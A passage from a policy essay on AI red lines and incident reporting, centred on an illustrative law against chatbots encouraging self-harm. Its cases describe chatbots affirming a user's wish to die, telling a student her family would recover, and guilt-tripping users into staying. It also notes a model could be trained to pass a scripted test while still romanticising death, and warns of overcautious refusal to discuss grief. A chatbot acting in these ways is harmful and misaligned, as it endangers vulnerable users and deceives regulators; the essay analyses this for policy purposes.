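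|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes, if the chatbot contributed even indirectly | No, but it could be an "AI hazard" | Possibly, because a series of events can count |
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Yes, even if the link is only alleged | Yes, as a near-harm event | Possibly, as separate events |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, if the system caused the death | No | No, unless the harm to health is serious |
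| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Probably not | No | No |

A definition of "incident" is therefore another threshold. A government that adopted the narrowest definition might never learn about the harms its red lines left out.

The Future Society recommends a broad definition, with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents immediately, and could report near misses through voluntary channels. This would keep trivial reports from overwhelming regulators, but the voluntary part is weak. Participants thought that purely voluntary systems lead companies to under-report even serious harms, because disclosure can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies would have even less reason to report a near miss that no family or journalist was likely to expose. If reporting is compulsory, however, companies may file poor reports just to comply. One compromise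 would be to require full reports of severe incidents but only counts of near misses.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law requires neither, though from July 2027 operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services. Counts of how often chatbots brought up suicide would have needed careful interpretation, because a chatbot that asks directly about suicidal thoughts may be doing what crisis workers recommend.

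Company reports also can't reveal a pattern spread across several companies. The Future Society suggests adding standard AI codes to existing reporting systems, such as those for public health. If hospitals used such a code to record a chatbot's apparent involvement in a suicide attempt, officials could link cases involving five different products.

Collecting reports doesn't by itself prevent harm. The Future Society notes that governments haven't settled whether a report should trigger automatic consequences or merely add to the evidence. Automatic bans would give companies a strong reason to hide incidents. A duty to reconsider the rules, and to publish the reasons for any decision not to change them, would be less threatening to companies.

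### An illustrative provision on self-harm

The following provision combines these devices. It is an illustration, and no government or campaign has proposed it.

1. **Prohibition.** An AI system must not encourage suicide or self-harm, or explain how to carry it out. Any reply that does so is a breach, whether or not it hurts anyone. Asking about suicidal thoughts, discussing them and expressing sympathy are not breaches.
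2. **Remedies.** The regulator may order a correction, a fine or the withdrawal of the system. It must order withdrawal if the provider intended the breaches, or if they were foreseeable and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards.
3. **Other duties.** Providers must assess and reasonably reduce other risks to users' mental health, and maintain a protocol for users in crisis.
4. **Reporting.** Within three days of learning of a death or serious injury, a provider must report it if there is reason to think that its system contributed. Every three months, providers must report the number of other known breaches and the number of complaints about lesser harms. Anyone else may report a case to the regulator.
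5. **Review.** Each year the regulator must publish combined figures for all providers, and either propose a new rule or explain why none is needed.
6. **Other law.** This provision leaves all other duties and remedies in force, and governments may adopt stricter rules. Complying with it does not prove that a system is safe. Its silence about a practice is not evidence that the practice is acceptable.

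The prohibition is a conduct line, so it needs no minimum number of victims. Its last sentence gives strong permission for frank and sympathetic conversation about suicide, because a company might otherwise decide it is safest to refuse to discuss the subject at all.

### Applying the provision to three cases

The first case is the 30-year-old man who died after a chatbot agreed in a few replies that wanting to die was reasonable. Under the provision, the first of those replies was a breach, and the provider would have to report his death once it had reason to think the chatbot contributed, even without proof. The provider might never learn of the death, because users who die and users who lose interest both stop logging in, so the provision also lets relatives and doctors report.

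The regulator would then examine the provider's safeguards. If they were reasonable, it could order a correction and impose a fine, and the chatbot would stay on the market. His family might find that hard to accept, but the regulator would have ruled that the provider broke the law, rather than dismissing the case because only one person had died. The family could also sue for damages.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she is a burden, and it replies that her family would soon recover from losing her. She closes the app and phones her sister. The EU's definition of a serious incident wouldn't cover this near miss, but the reply breaches the provision and goes into the quarterly count if the provider detects it. If a provider reported 100 such replies in one quarter and 400 in the next, after updating its model, the regulator could act before anybody died.

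The weakness is that companies will find more breaches if they look harder. A careful company could report 400 and a careless one ten, so to compare the companies, the regulator would need to audit samples of conversations. That would mean reading some people's most private messages. SB 243 avoids this privacy problem by requiring reports to leave out identifiers and personal information, but such reports give the state no way to check the companies' figures.

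The pattern of minor harms is the hardest case. Suppose a companion chatbot says it will be lonely whenever someone tries to log off, and thousands of users sleep badly and see less of their friends. Nobody mentions suicide, so the provider has not breached the prohibition. It would still have to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm, and complaints would appear in the published figures. If several companies' figures showed the same problem, the regulator would have to propose a new rule or explain why not. One possible model is SB 1119's requirement to prevent chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. But people who are fond of a chatbot may not complain about it, so the figures could easily miss most of the harm.

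### Precise, vague and broad wording

The word "encourage" is open to interpretation, so a regulator might want to replace it with a test, such as failing any chatbot that gives more than one encouraging reply in a thousand scripted conversations. Companies would know exactly what was required, but they could also train a model to pass the test while it still romanticised death over weeks of conversation about philosophy.

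This is an instance of the specification problem, which *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports from interviews. Those interviews were about AI that automates AI research, which is much harder to define than encouragement of suicide, and the sample was small and not random, with 25 of 182 invited researchers taking part. Still, the problem arises wherever a regulator replaces a harm with a score.

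Some participants also worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and that one set too late would be useless. Almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency, and some sceptics of red lines said they preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits. Field and colleagues' findings suggest that a reporting duty could win support from people who would reject the prohibition it accompanies.

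Vague wording causes a different problem. After the Global Call for AI Red Lines launched, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained there that the statement didn't name any lines. He thought the campaign's separate list of examples hardly differed from a general call for regulation. He invented some deliberately terrible red lines, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population, and said he couldn't clearly distinguish them from the campaign's examples. He predicted conflict when signatories discovered that they had agreed to different things.

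Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA replied that putting a specific red line in the statement would probably have made the project fail. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. He also argued that a somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful, like a limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant. A treaty could state the prohibition and leave a technical body to define it precisely and update the definition as the science changed.

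Habryka is right that a developer can't obey a line that nobody has specified, and Segerie's technical body is a reasonable way to specify it later. But under that arrangement, specialists would decide how much harm falls below the line instead of diplomats, and their meetings get less public attention. A treaty could limit this risk by letting the body change the tests for a breach but not the prohibition itself.

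Broad wording can restrict lawful speech and useful technology. The EU acknowledges that its ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression, and defends it as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. Before the EU settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the ban could go further than intended, particularly for open-source AI, whose developers have little control over how people use a model after downloading it. AlgorithmWatch wanted the ban to apply only to systems whose makers neither take adequate precautions nor correct misuse.

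The broadest wording in the illustrative provision is the duty to reduce "other risks to users' mental health". An open-source developer might be unable to comply, and a cautious company might respond by refusing to discuss grief. Duties to notify someone carry a similar risk. SB 1119 would require operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, and a teenager who is afraid of his parents might then stop confiding in anyone.

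### What negotiators would accept

Each added duty gives governments another reason to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that negotiators have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of the five devices, and that agreement on one doesn't affect the others. Their chance of agreeing on all five is only

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Participants in the Athens session on red lines already expected governments to avoid binding international limits. The Future Society reports that they preferred gradual steps, such as rules for government purchasing and model laws that each country could adapt. The campaign argues that even rival governments want to avoid disasters, but this argument doesn't extend to the lesser duties. China and the United States can cooperate against engineered pandemics without agreeing on limits to teenagers' chatbot use.

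Some of these devices are easier to agree on than others. A savings clause and a statement that the list is incomplete create no new agency and require nothing of companies. A review date commits governments only to meet again. Reporting and graded duties are much more demanding, because they require inspectors and require companies to disclose their failures. Negotiators could therefore put the first three in the treaty and leave the other two to national law.

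That would make agreement more likely, but people who suffer harms below the line would depend on their own governments, many of which have no such rules. A treaty could reduce the gap by requiring every country to have some system for reporting AI incidents, while letting each country design its own. The Future Society recommends a similar approach, in which national systems can differ but still exchange reports, and poorer countries receive money to build theirs.
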